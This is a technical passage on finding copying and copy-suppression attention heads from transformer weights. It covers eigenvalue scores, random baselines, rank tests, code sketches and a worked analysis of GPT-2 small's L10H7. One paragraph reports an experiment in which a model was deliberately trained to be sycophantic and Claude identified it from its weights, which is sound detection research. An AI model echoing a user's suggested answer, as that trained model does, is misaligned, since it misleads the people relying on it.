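The last two rows of the table are versions of the diagonal rank test. For each token, the test ranks the diagonal entry among all the entries in its column. A copying head should have most diagonal entries at or near the top. McDougall and colleagues apply the test in reverse, since a head that suppresses the tokens it attends to should have the most negative entry of each column on the diagonal.

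The column for token t is A times the t-th column of B, so the whole matrix never has to be in memory. An analyst can process the tokens in batches or take a random sample of a few thousand. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token's own logit would be in the top 10 by chance only 0.02% of the time, so even a small share of high ranks is informative. Using the top k also allows for near-duplicates of a token, such as the same word with a capital letter or a leading space.

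The test is less sensitive than the eigenvalues to how the matrix is built, because neither centring nor the rescaling of columns by layer normalisation changes the ranks within a column. The choice between W_E and the effective embedding still affects the result.

The rank test, however, ignores how much a token raises its own logit. A token passes if it raises its own logit by 0.001 and all others by less, just as it would if it raised its own by 10. The trace and the rank test therefore complement each other.

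An analyst can also restrict the diagonal to the tokens that matter for a particular question. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of two fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model, and asked which version was sycophantic. Kundu had trained that version to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude built each head's OV circuit and compared how strongly it copied answer labels (A to D and 1 to 4) with how strongly it copied random tokens. In one of the two versions, late heads copied the labels far more. Claude chose correctly in all six runs, across three pairs of models. Kundu notes that the task suited the method because about half the training data required the sycophantic model to copy a label.

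### Other measures with the same name

Many papers use "copying score" or a similar name for a different measure. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), the score is the percentage of cases in which a given token is among the top 5 logits after applying the OV matrix to the residual stream. Checking for the next item in a sequence instead of the token itself gives a "successor score", which would pick out the next-letter head.

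Papers on larger open models often compute copying scores by running the model. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) studies Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and defines its copying score as a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit on repeated random sequences. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) uses token and concept copying scores to measure a head's causal importance for copying in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. *Copying Before Suppression* reports a "subject-copying output score" of 0.674 for L5H9 in Pythia 160M. None of these scores is comparable with an eigenvalue score, even when the range looks similar.

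### What a random head scores

A head with random weights is the natural zero point for the copying score. The standard model of such a head is the Ginibre matrix, a square matrix whose entries are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution. Its eigenvalues spread over a disc around zero, with some extra ones exactly on the real line. Their real parts show the same balance of positive and negative as those of OV circuits in untrained models.

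A freshly initialised head scores zero on average because initialisation draws the entries of W_O from a distribution symmetric about zero. Flipping the sign of W_O flips the sign of every eigenvalue, so a score of s is as likely as a score of −s. This holds for any W_E and W_U, including tied ones.

The score's spread around zero shrinks as the head's dimension grows. For an n by n Ginibre matrix with entries of variance 1, the trace is a sum of n independent entries, so its standard deviation is √n. The eigenvalues fill a disc of radius √n almost evenly, so their absolute values average about ⅔√n and add up to about ⅔n√n. Dividing the trace by this sum gives a score with a standard deviation of about 1.5/n, which is 0.023 for a head with 64 dimensions and 0.012 for one with 128. For the four-dimensional heads in Adhikari's two-head model it is nearly 0.4, so a moderate score there could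 easily arise by chance.

Unlike Ginibre matrices, real heads often concentrate their effect in a few directions, so they behave like smaller matrices and their scores vary more. A baseline built from the model under study is therefore better. There are three ways to build one, and each keeps a different part of the trained model fixed.

**Fresh weights.** The analyst initialises the same architecture with its original random scheme and scores every head, keeping only the architecture of the trained model. For some models, the developers have published a checkpoint from before training, which serves the same purpose. Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, used such checkpoints for two Pythia models and found that the QK circuits of all heads were at the random baseline.

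**Random directions.** Li's main baseline for QK circuits, which also applies to OV circuits, keeps a matrix's singular values and replaces its directions with random ones. If the full OV matrix has the decomposition U S V^T, swapping the factors shows that its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the 64 by 64 matrix S V^T U. With random directions, V^T U is close to a Gaussian matrix up to scale, so the analyst can draw Gaussian matrices G and score S G. The overall scale of G doesn't matter because it cancels in the score.

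**Shuffled tokens.** The analyst keeps both factors of the full OV matrix but randomly reassigns the rows of A to tokens. The head still reads and writes in the same directions, but a token's input is no longer paired with its own output. Centring makes each column of A sum to zero, so the trace averages exactly zero over all shuffles.

The following code continues the earlier sketch for L10H7, with 200 shuffles:

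```python
def copying_score(m):
    lam = torch.linalg.eigvals(m)
    return (lam.sum() / lam.abs().sum()).real.item()

write = W_O[layer, head] @ W_U            # 64 x vocabulary
read = W_E @ W_V[layer, head // group]    # vocabulary x 64
n_vocab = write.size(1)

score = copying_score(write @ read)
baseline = [copying_score(write[:, torch.randperm(n_vocab)] @ read)
            for _ in range(200)]
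```

### Why there is no universal threshold

A score outside the random range shows only that training has shaped the head. When Li compared the QK circuits of GPT-2 small with the random-direction baseline, 141 of 144 heads differed by more than two standard deviations on at least one of two measures. If trained OV circuits are similar, nearly every head will have a score statistically distinguishable from zero, including heads that mostly do something other than copying. The baseline does not establish how far above zero a score must be to show that copying is a head's main function.

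Scores also depend on which matrix the analyst uses. The TransformerLens demonstration notebook computes the score for every head in GPT-2 small in two ways, from W_OV alone and from the full OV matrix with W_E. The first tests whether the head writes along the directions it reads, and the second tests whether tokens raise their own logits. The two sets of scores are highly but not perfectly correlated, and the notebook doesn't explain several outliers. A cut-off chosen for one version therefore may not suit the other.

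Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, give an example of how the choice of vectors matters. They trained a three-layer model on sequences of vectors in which each term is a constant multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. Plots of the first layer's OV matrices didn't look like copying. But when they applied the matrices to vectors from the model's own residual stream, the output was roughly 2.1 to 2.5 times the input, and a straight line explained 83% of the variance, compared with only 60% for random vectors. The plots hid the copying because about 84% of what the heads wrote lay outside the space that the embedding uses.

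Another of Kundu's experiments shows that ranking heads can be easier than choosing a cut-off. Kundu gave Claude only the middle layers of three small character-level models, without the embedding or unembedding, and asked it to find the induction heads. Claude computed the spectra of the QK and OV products, measured how strongly heads were connected across layers, and compared the results with random matrices. In all 15 runs, every head it named had a higher measured induction score than every head it left out. But in two of the three models, it also named heads that scored only 0.03 to 0.19, below Kundu's cut-off of 0.3.

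An analyst should rank the heads within one model, look for a gap in the ranking, and report the baseline's spread and the choice of matrices along with the scores. The heads above the gap are candidates for other tests.

### Scores in trained models

In their one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads to be significantly copying. This agreed with their direct inspection of the expanded weights, and the diagonal entries also leaned strongly positive. They regarded the score as strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits. In GPT-2 small, L11H11 is identified in the TransformerLens notebook as a head with a high score and the spectrum expected of a copier.

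The score can also help identify inputs on which a model will fail. Three toy transformers learned to predict 24-letter strings, each made of a random block of six letters repeated four times. They had one or two attention layers, no MLPs and fewer than about 10,000 parameters. One of the one-layer models used smeared keys, which mix each position's key with the previous one so that a single layer can perform induction.

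The direct path W_U W_E also maps tokens to tokens, so the same formula applies to it. Its score was close to −1 in all three models, so the current letter strongly lowered its own logit. Several heads also had negative scores. These models should therefore have a higher loss on strings that contain double letters, such as repeats of AABBCC, even though they are valid and can occur in training. The loss did rise in the one-layer model with smeared keys, from 1.24 on ordinary test strings to 2.31 on strings with double letters, and in the two-layer model, from 1.40 to 2.31.

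A high copying score can still leave questions open, as in a character-level model trained on texts by Nietzsche. Of the model's 24 heads, arranged in six layers of four, L5H0 scored highest at 0.615, and the next highest scored 0.35. Both scores are far outside the random range given by the 1.5/n estimate for 64 dimensions, but the gap between them makes L5H0 the clear candidate for a copying head.

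The analysis then examined which characters L5H0 copies. Raw diagonal entries tend to be larger for characters with long embedding and unembedding vectors, so the analysis divided each entry by the lengths of those two vectors. The quotation mark scored highest, at 0.594. L5H0 was an induction head, though this score had suggested that it might keep track of open quotations. In a handful of test sentences, it mostly attended to whatever character had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. When "dog" replaced "cat" in a sentence, its attention moved to the corresponding letter of the new word.

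The OV result for brackets was also misleading, because the QK circuit didn't select the brackets that still needed closing. Attending to "(" raised the logit of ")" by 0.556 on the same normalised scale, as a head that closes brackets would need to do, but the head attended to the most recent bracket whether or not it had already been closed.

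## Finding suppression heads by negative eigenvalues

On average, a head with a copying score well below zero lowers the logits of the tokens it attends to. If the score is close to −1, almost no combination of tokens raises its own logits either. Because W_U is centred, "lower" here means relative to the other logits.

The eigenvectors show which tokens suppress one another. Suppose the gender head from the earlier example has every sign reversed. Attending to "he" subtracts 1.5 from the logit of "he" and 2.5 from that of "him", and adds 2 to the logits of "she" and "her". The nonzero eigenvalues are −8, 1 and 1, and the score is −0.6. The eigenvector for −8 has "he" and "him" on one side and "she" and "her" on the other, so attending to a word of one gender lowers the logits of both forms of that gender. The two eigenvalues of 1 belong to the contrasts between "he" and "him" and between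 "she" and "her". They make the attended form's logit fall less than that of the other form of the same gender, but the −8 is large enough that each token still lowers its own logit by 1.5.

### The search procedure

A search for suppression heads has five steps:

1. Compute the copying score of every head and rank the heads from lowest to highest.
2. Keep the heads whose scores fall below the random baseline, and look for a gap in the ranking.
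3. Weight each remaining head by the size of its output.
4. Inspect the eigenvectors that belong to the largest negative eigenvalues.
5. Run the model on text and record where the head attends.

Few heads should fall in the negative tail. McDougall and colleagues say that heads that mainly reduce confidence in particular tokens are rare, because most attention heads copy.

The third step is necessary because the score does not measure a head's strength. One measure of that strength is the trace divided by the vocabulary size, which is the average effect of a token on its own logit. This average is comparable between heads because the final normalisation divides all their outputs at a given position by the same standard deviation.

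The weights alone don't show how much attention ordinary tokens receive. A head with a strongly negative OV circuit suppresses very little if nearly all its attention goes to the first token of the text. A better measure multiplies each token's diagonal entry by the attention that token receives, then averages over a sample of text.

For the fourth step, each eigenvalue of a nonsymmetric matrix has two eigenvectors, a right one v and a left one u. If they are scaled so that u · v = 1, and the matrix has a full set of eigenvectors, then

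M = Σ_k λ_k v_k u_k^T

Attending to token t adds λ_k u_k[t] v_k to the logits through direction k. The left eigenvector u_k shows which attended tokens activate the direction, and the right eigenvector v_k shows which logits change. The token's effect on its own logit through this direction is λ_k u_k[t] v_k[t]. These effects sum to λ_k over the whole vocabulary, so sorting tokens by them shows which ones contribute most to a negative eigenvalue. If most of it comes from tokens that rarely occur in text, the head's score is weak evidence of its normal behavior.

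This code continues the earlier sketches. It ranks all the heads by score, then lists the 20 tokens that contribute most to the largest negative eigenvalue of the lowest-scoring head:

```python
heads = []
for l in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    for h in range(model.cfg.n_heads):
        small = W_O[l, h] @ middle @ W_V[l, h // group]
        own_effect = small.trace().item() / n_vocab
        heads.append((copying_score(small), own_effect, l, h))
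heads.sort()                                  # lowest scores first

score, own_effect, l, h = heads[0]
write = W_O[l, h] @ W_U                       # 64 x vocabulary
read = W_E @ W_V[l, h // group]               # vocabulary x 64
lam, right = torch.linalg.eig((write @ read).T)
left = torch.linalg.inv(right)

k = lam.real.argmin()
moved = write.T.to(lam.dtype) @ right[:, k]   # v: logits that change
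trigger = read.to(lam.dtype) @ left[k]        # u times the eigenvalue
share = (moved * trigger).real                # sums to the real part of lam[k]
top = share.argsort()[:20].tolist()
print(model.tokenizer.convert_ids_to_tokens(top))
```

The largest positive and negative entries of `moved` show the two opposed sets of tokens. Which set comes out positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both u and v changes nothing.

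### How researchers first noticed these heads

Researchers found suppression heads through their behavior before anyone searched for them by eigenvalue. Olsson and colleagues scored attention heads on prefix matching and copying in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the models with more than 16 layers, a few heads scored well on prefix matching but negatively on copying. The team called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them among their unexplained curiosities.

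Olsson and colleagues measured copying from the heads' outputs on random tokens. They compared how much a head raised the attended token's logit with how much it raised the logits of all the tokens in the sample, counting any decrease as zero. A negative score therefore meant that a head favoured other tokens, but it did not measure how far the head lowered the attended token's logit. The measure correlated well with the eigenvalue score in small attention-only models, but the anti-copying heads were in much larger models with MLPs, for which Olsson and colleagues considered eigenvalue analysis much more complicated.

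Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found two such heads in GPT-2 small while studying one task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The logit of the correct name exceeded that of the repeated name by 3.56 on average. To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the logits directly or through MLPs, but not through other heads.

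Replacing L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 reduced the difference sharply. These "name mover" heads attend to the right name and copy it. Replacing L10H7 or L11H10 increased the difference, so these two heads had been working against the right answer. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads.

They then tested the heads' OV circuits. They took the residual stream at each name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result to logits. Over 1,000 samples, they counted how often the name was among the top five tokens. The name movers all scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the negative name movers, they reversed the sign of the OV matrix first, so that a high score meant strong suppression. These heads scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

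This is a version of the diagonal rank test restricted to names, so it doesn't show how the heads treat other tokens. Neither Wang and colleagues nor McDougall and colleagues report an eigenvalue score for L10H7 or L11H10, but the code above computes both scores.

Removing one head at a time can hide this kind of suppression. Wang and colleagues isolated a circuit of 26 heads that performs most of the task, with a logit difference of about 3.1. The difference was 3.13 without L11H10, 3.27 without L10H7, and 4.07 without both. McDougall and colleagues explain why the heads can compensate for each other: L10H7 lowers a prediction first, which leaves L11H10 less to suppress, so L11H10 suppresses more when L10H7 is removed. A search by eigenvalues avoids this problem because it examines each head's weights separately.

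On random sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, the negative name movers also lowered the logit of the correct next token, like the anti-copying heads that Olsson and colleagues described. McDougall and colleagues compared the two behaviors in GPT-2, Pythia and other model families, including a Pythia model with more than 6 billion parameters. Among heads that suppressed both the correct name in the naming task and the correct token in repeated sequences, the strengths of the two effects were strongly correlated. They concluded that both effects come from copy suppression. In a repeated sequence, induction heads predict the next token, and a later head then attends to that token's earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit.

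### One OV circuit, several jobs

A negative OV circuit determines the effect of attending to a token, but not which token the head attends to, so heads with the same copying score can behave differently. Suppose a head subtracts 2 from the logit of whatever token it attends to, which gives it a copying score of −1, and the text so far is "The dog saw the cat and the". If the model is about to predict "dog" and the head attends to "dog", it suppresses a repeat. If it attends to the final "the", it makes "the the" less likely. If it attends equally to every position, it slightly penalises all the words used so far.

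Heads with similar spectra can therefore do quite different jobs:

| Job | What the head attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict | weakens that prediction |
| Excluding a candidate | a token that is a wrong answer in this context | helps the right answer |
| Cancelling the current token | the current position | offsets the direct path's tendency to repeat the token |
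| Sharpening a contrast | members of one or both of two competing sets | widens the gap between the sets |

In the naming task, two kinds of head lower the logit of the name they attend to, but with opposite effects on the answer. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the correct name, so they weaken the correct answer. The suppression heads that *Copying Before Suppression* describes in Pythia models attend to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, so they help the model answer correctly. GPT-2 small also has a head, L9H7, that attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and writes against it.

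Cancelling the current token matters most in models with tied embeddings, where the direct path tends to predict that the current token will repeat. A head that attends to the current position could offset this with a negative OV circuit, and an analyst who looked only at its spectrum could mistake it for a copy suppression head. McDougall and colleagues consider this one possible reason that negative heads form. They found the strongest ones in GPT-2 small and Stanford's GPT-2 models, which all have tied embeddings. But negative heads also occur in models with untied embeddings, so cancelling the current token can't be the whole explanation. They suggest checking whether these heads mostly attend to the current token early in training.

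A head that increases the contrast between two tokens may not have a score in the negative tail. In Adhikari's two-head model, the first head's output was closest to the sum of the two names' embeddings, and the second head's was closest to the correct name minus the wrong one. Adding the two outputs roughly cancelled the wrong name. The second head attended to the second occurrence of the repeated name and to the name that occurred only once, wherever that name appeared. Half of the second head's eigenvalues were positive, so ranking heads by score could easily miss it. The reversed gender head is easier to find because one large negative eigenvalue dominates its spectrum.

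To tell the jobs apart, an analyst can run the model on ordinary text and estimate what it is about to predict with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream just before the head into logits using W_U. The analyst then separately adds up the head's attention to the current position, to earlier occurrences of the predicted tokens, and to tokens that follow an earlier occurrence of the current token. Repeated random sequences are less useful here because, once induction heads have predicted the next token, attending to the predicted token and attending by prefix matching select the same position.

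What a head does in a trained model doesn't necessarily explain why training produced it. Wang and colleagues guess that negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, because a confident wrong prediction leads to a very high training loss. McDougall and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-2 small, where three negative heads (L8H10, L10H7 and L11H10) made the output distribution more spread out, while most heads made it more concentrated. This effect could also be a side effect of suppressing naive copying, another explanation they propose.

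### Evidence beyond GPT-2 small

There is little evidence beyond toy models that large language models have negative OV spectra. In a blog post about their work on copy suppression, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing say they "continually found" heads with generally negative W_OV eigenvalues in Llama and other models, but they don't name the heads or give any figures.

Their remark concerns W_OV, not the full OV matrix. A negative eigenvalue of W_OV means the head writes the reverse of a direction it reads, which cancels information that earlier layers have copied to the destination. Whether it also lowers the attended token's logit depends on W_E and W_U, which are separate matrices in models such as Llama-2. The post notes that no other head looked as clean as L10H7 when they projected heads' outputs onto the unembedding directions. Suppression in larger models may therefore work partly through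 directions that don't correspond to single tokens.

McDougall and colleagues also measured suppression in Llama-2 on ordinary text, using the heads' direct effects on the logits instead of eigenvalues. The clearest examples were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. Their effects were much smaller than those of the strongest heads in smaller models, which McDougall and colleagues interpret as a sign that larger models spread the behavior over more heads. A cut-off for output size chosen on GPT-2 small could therefore discard every suppression head in Llama-2. Some Llama-2 heads suppressed copies on ordinary text but not in repeated random sequences, so a search using only repeated random sequences would miss them.

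Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied Llama-2 in more detail in *Forbidden Facts*. They asked the 7-billion-parameter chat model to complete a factual statement but forbade it to use a particular word. Forbidding the right answer made the odds of that answer more than a thousand times lower than forbidding a wrong one did. They split the model into 1,057 components and found that 35 of them, including 28 attention heads, were enough to reproduce the suppression.

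For each head, they calculated a suppression score from the weights: a token's effect on its own logit minus its effect on another token's logit, averaged over pairs of tokens. The ten most important heads averaged −1.22, and the other heads averaged 0.12. This score is closely related to the eigenvalues. In a centred matrix M with N tokens, the entries of each column add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries in token t's column average −M_tt / (N − 1). The average difference is then

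(1/N) Σ_t [M_tt + M_tt / (N − 1)] = trace of M / (N − 1)

*Forbidden Facts* also passes the logits through a softmax and converts the probabilities to log-odds, but this hardly changes the differences when all the probabilities are small. A negative suppression score therefore implies a negative copying score for the same matrix, although the paper reports no eigenvalues. Unlike the copying score, the suppression score also depends on the head's strength.

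These heads varied widely in how much they attended to the forbidden word. The most important head, L18H9, gave it 57.1% of its attention on average and had a suppression score of about −2.5. L31H27, also among the 35 components, gave it only 0.04% and scored −0.4. Another head, L19H13, attended to the forbidden word more than L31H27 did and had a more negative OV circuit, but wasn't among the 35. So even a negative score together with attention to the right word doesn't establish that a head matters for a particular behavior.

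*Copying Before Suppression* adds evidence about when such heads form. For a period early in training, Pythia models favor the repeated name in the naming task. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model favored the correct name over the repeated one on only 31.7% of prompts. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, but the head that later suppresses it put less than 1% of its attention on the name's second occurrence and barely lowered the name's logit. Both the attention and the suppression increased as accuracy recovered.

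This order fits the idea that suppression develops in response to naive copying. Putting the suppression head's final weights into the early model recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in the logit difference, depending on the model's size. But this changed the QK and OV circuits together, so it doesn't show which of them was limiting the head's performance. Pythia has 154 public checkpoints for each model, and computing the copying score at each one would show whether the OV circuit became negative before the head learned to attend to the repeated name.

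## A worked case: the copy suppression head in GPT-2 small

McDougall and colleagues started with the weights of L10H7 and concluded that copy suppression accounts for at least 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text. Their evidence from the weights was the diagonal of the full OV matrix, and they did not compute an eigenvalue score. But the diagonal entries and the eigenvalues both sum to the trace, so a diagonal that is negative almost everywhere gives a negative copying score.

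For example, earlier layers predict a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". L10H7 attends to the first "love" and lowers the logit of "love", which lets the model predict "war". When McDougall and colleagues removed the head, the model predicted "love".

### Where the head makes a difference

The full OV matrix describes only a head's direct effect on the logits, so it can explain the head's role only if most of the head's total effect is direct. McDougall and colleagues checked this with mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over a dataset. On OpenWebText, ablating L10H7's direct path to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, while ablating its paths through later layers raised it by only 0.0016.

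They then sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head was most useful, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, three conditions held:

- Just before L10H7, the model's ten most likely predictions included a token that already occurred in the text.
- That token was one of the two that L10H7 attended to most.
- Its logit was one of the ten that L10H7 lowered most.

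In a passage about easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, for instance, the head lowered the logit of a second "Adobe" where the right continuation was "passwords".

### The OV circuit

McDougall and colleagues built the full OV matrix with the effective embedding and ran the diagonal rank test in reverse. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit was among the 10 that L10H7 lowered most when attending to it. For 98.86% of tokens, it was among the 5% of logits lowered most. By chance, these figures would be 0.02% and 5%.

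The ranks don't determine the trace, because they don't give the sizes of the diagonal entries, but the trace is almost certainly negative. A centred column averages zero, so an entry in its bottom 5% is almost certainly negative. For the trace to be positive, the other 1.14% of tokens would have to raise their own logits by about 87 times as much, on average, as the rest lower theirs. The copying score is therefore almost certainly negative too, though we can't tell from the ranks how close it is to −1.

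The following code continues the earlier sketches. It computes both percentages, then the eigenvalue score of the same matrix:

```python
# E: one row per token, holding the first MLP's output for that token
write = W_O[10, 7] @ W_U                  # 64 x vocabulary
read = E.double() @ W_V[10, 7]            # vocabulary x 64

ranks = []
for batch in torch.arange(n_vocab).split(500):
    effects = read[batch] @ write         # one row per attended token
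    own = effects[torch.arange(len(batch)), batch]
    ranks.append((effects < own[:, None]).sum(1) + 1)   # 1 = lowered most
ranks = torch.cat(ranks)

print((ranks <= 10).double().mean(), (ranks <= 0.05 * n_vocab).double().mean())
print(copying_score(write @ read))
```

The input to a layer 10 head is never a pure effective embedding, so McDougall and colleagues repeated the test on OpenWebText. They took every pair of positions where L10H7 put more than 10% of its attention on the source token and calculated that token's contribution to the logits. In 78.24% of pairs, the source token was among the 10 tokens whose logits were lowered most. This is close to the earlier 84.70%, which suggests that the weights describe the head's behavior on real text fairly well.

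Many of the exceptions are function words. The least suppressed tokens include " of", " that", " their", " for", " the" and " to". They are few, so they hardly affect the trace, but they are some of the most common tokens in English. Weighting the diagonal by token frequency would therefore probably make its average less negative.

L10H7 also suppresses related forms of the token it attends to. In 42.00% of pairs, the source token was among the 10 most lowered tokens but was not lowered the most. In 90% of these cases, the most lowered token was a variant of the source token: a singular or plural form, another form of the same verb, or the same word with a capital letter or a leading space. For example, attending to " prisons" lowered " prison" most. The tokenizer splits "Berkeley" into "Ber" and "keley" when no space precedes it, and attending to "keley" lowered " Berkeley".

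Similar embeddings explain part of this, but the average cosine similarity between the source token and the variant was only 0.520. McDougall and colleagues suggest calling the behavior semantic copy suppression.

A head that suppresses whole families of words can have a copying score well above −1. Suppose, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary, that attending to either of two forms of a word lowers its own logit by 2 and the other form's by 3. The eigenvalues are −5 for the two forms together and 1 for the difference between them, so the copying score is −4/6, or about −0.67, even though the head strongly suppresses both forms. If each form instead lowered the other's logit by only 1, the eigenvalues would be −3 and −1, and the score would be −1.

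### The QK circuit

To test whether L10H7 attends to tokens the model is about to predict, McDougall and colleagues needed a query that represents a prediction. A component that raises the logit of "love" writes along the row of W_U for "love", so they used the rows of W_U as queries and effective embeddings as keys:

W_U W_QK E

Each row of this matrix corresponds to a predicted token and each column to an attended token. The diagonal entry was the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, so predicting almost any token directs L10H7's attention to that same token.

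A simpler explanation to rule out is that the head attends to earlier copies of the current token, regardless of what the model predicts. This kind of head might also pass the test, because GPT-2 small has tied embeddings, so a query that represents a predicted token resembles one that represents the current token. But such a head takes its query from the current token's representation, so it should do at least as well with effective embeddings as queries.

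L10H7's diagonal entries have a median rank of 1 with unembedding queries but between 64 and 79 with embedding queries. L3H0, which attends to duplicates of the current token, shows the opposite pattern, with a median rank of about 1,900 with unembedding queries and 2 with embedding queries. The control therefore rules out plain same-token matching as the explanation for L10H7's attention. A rank of 64 to 79 is still very high in a vocabulary of 50,000, so the head also responds somewhat to the current token.

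The choice of embedding matters a lot in the same comparison. L10H7's median rank worsens from 1 to 166 with unembedding queries and the raw W_E as keys.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

These tests show what the head would do with idealised inputs. To find out how much of L10H7's actual behavior copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They call this copy-suppression-preserving ablation.

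At a destination position D, the head's output is a sum of vectors r_S = A_DS W_OV x_S, one for each source position S. The ablation restricts this sum in two ways:

1. The OV part projects each r_S onto the unembedding direction of the source token and discards the result if it would raise that token's logit. With u_S as the unit vector in that direction, it keeps only min(0, r_S · u_S) u_S.
2. The QK part ranks the source tokens by how strongly the model already predicts them at D, according to the logit lens. It keeps the vectors from the top 5% and replaces the others with their averages.

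In "All's fair in love and", the head can then do little more than lower the logit of "love".

The measure of success is the KL divergence from the model's normal output probabilities p to the ablated ones q, Σ p log(p / q), which is zero if the two are identical. McDougall and colleagues averaged this over OpenWebText for their ablation (D_CSPA) and for mean ablation of the head's direct effect (D_MA):

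effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

The restricted head preserved 76.9% of the head's effect, leaving 23.1% of the divergence caused by removing the head's direct effect. In the 1% of predictions where mean ablation had the largest effect, it preserved 88.1%. Restricting only the OV part preserved 81.1% of the effect and restricting only the QK part preserved 95.2%, so most of the loss came from restricting what the head writes.

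McDougall and colleagues also applied the ablation to other heads in layers 9 to 11. L10H7 had the highest score, but the OV and QK restrictions also preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads. The 76.9% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and should be compared with the scores of those heads rather than with zero.

The choice of KL divergence also matters because it gives little weight to tokens that were already improbable, and the QK part discards the head's effects on such tokens. The ablation explained 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on each prediction. Gains and losses cancel in the average, and L10H7 makes almost as many predictions worse as it makes better.

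### What the head reads in its query

The QK part of the ablation selects tokens that the model predicts, but it leaves the head's attention weights on those tokens unchanged. A stricter test recalculates the attention to each token using only the component of the query input along that token's unembedding direction. This preserved just 25% of the head's effect, even with the OV circuit unrestricted.

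Many of the failures involved proper nouns and similar words. McDougall and colleagues therefore extended the projection to include the unembedding directions of related word forms, and they fitted a scale and a bias for each vocabulary token. These changes raised the figure to 61%.

| Restriction on L10H7 | Effect preserved |
|---|---|
| OV part: writes only against the attended token | 81.1% |
| QK part: writes only from tokens the model already predicts | 95.2% |
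| Both parts | 76.9% |
| Attention recalculated from unembedding directions alone | 25% |
| The same, with related forms and fitted scales and biases | 61% |

After the adjustment, 57 of 6,000 predictions still diverged substantially from the normal model's. In 39 of these, L10H7 attended most to a capitalised word. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that their projection misses some cases of copy suppression, not that the head has a separate function.

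In the naming task, L10H7's preference for the correct name has been traced mainly to the outputs of two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. But the part of those outputs perpendicular to the name's unembedding direction contributed slightly more than the part along it. It is still unknown what the perpendicular part represents.

In their blog post, McDougall and colleagues say they long believed that the unembedding was the head's main query input, because they had only run experiments that made it look that way. The 95.72% result shows that an unembedding direction is enough to make the head attend to a token in an idealised setting. Only an intervention on the running model showed that the head normally relies on more than this direction.

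### L11H10 and self-repair

L11H10 also performs copy suppression, though to a lesser extent than L10H7, and about half of L10H7's indirect effect on the loss passes through it. When McDougall and colleagues ablated all of L10H7's indirect paths, the loss rose by 0.0016, compared with 0.0008 when they left the path into L11H10 intact.

The way L11H10 makes up for a missing L10H7 is an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. McDougall and colleagues studied it in the naming task by ablating the name movers. For each later component c, they compared its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x_c, with its contribution afterwards, y_c. Its share of the self-repair is then

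(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum runs over all the later components. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. With the name movers gone, the model no longer predicts the correct name as strongly, so the two heads have less reason to attend to it and suppress it less. In a related experiment, McDougall and colleagues replaced the name movers' input to the two heads with activations from sentences about unrelated names. Both heads then attended about equally to the correct name and to the first occurrence of the repeated one.

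Backup heads contribute to self-repair in a different way. They copy names, but they attend less to a name that the name movers are already copying. When the name movers are missing, the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves. An analyst who ablates a copying head will underestimate its direct effect, both because backup heads compensate and because the ablation removes the suppression that the head triggers.

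### Suppressing copies, whether true or false

Other researchers came across L10H7 and L11H10 while studying how models handle false statements. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favored the false answer over the true one on 96% of these prompts.

L10H7 and L11H10 contributed 33% and 37% of the total effect of the heads that worked against the false answer. Both mainly attended to the false answer and lowered its logit, as expected from copy suppression heads. Multiplying their attention to that token by five raised the share of prompts where the true answer outscored the false one from 4% to about 50%.

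The two heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether it is true or false. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the heads suppress only falsehoods by replacing the false statement in each prompt with a true one. If they did, increasing their attention should not reduce accuracy. But GPT-2 small gave the right answer less than 90% of the time with five times the attention, and less than 70% with ten times.

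Campregher and colleagues also found that the heads do little to help the model recall facts. When they increased attention to the false answer tenfold, GPT-2 small gave the true answer for 71% of the prompts whose subject contained it, but for only 23% of the others. Suppressing the false answer helps only if the model can get the true one from elsewhere, such as the prompt's subject.

### Other models

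In their 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues ran the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. The two heads that stood out were among the three that most reduced the model's preference for the correct name in the naming task. The weights test thus found suppression heads in a second model, though one from the same family.

Weaker cases of copy suppression also appear in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), so dropout is not necessary for copy suppression. Across the models compared, L10H7 scored higher than any other head on both suppressing the correct name and anti-induction, so it is an extreme example.

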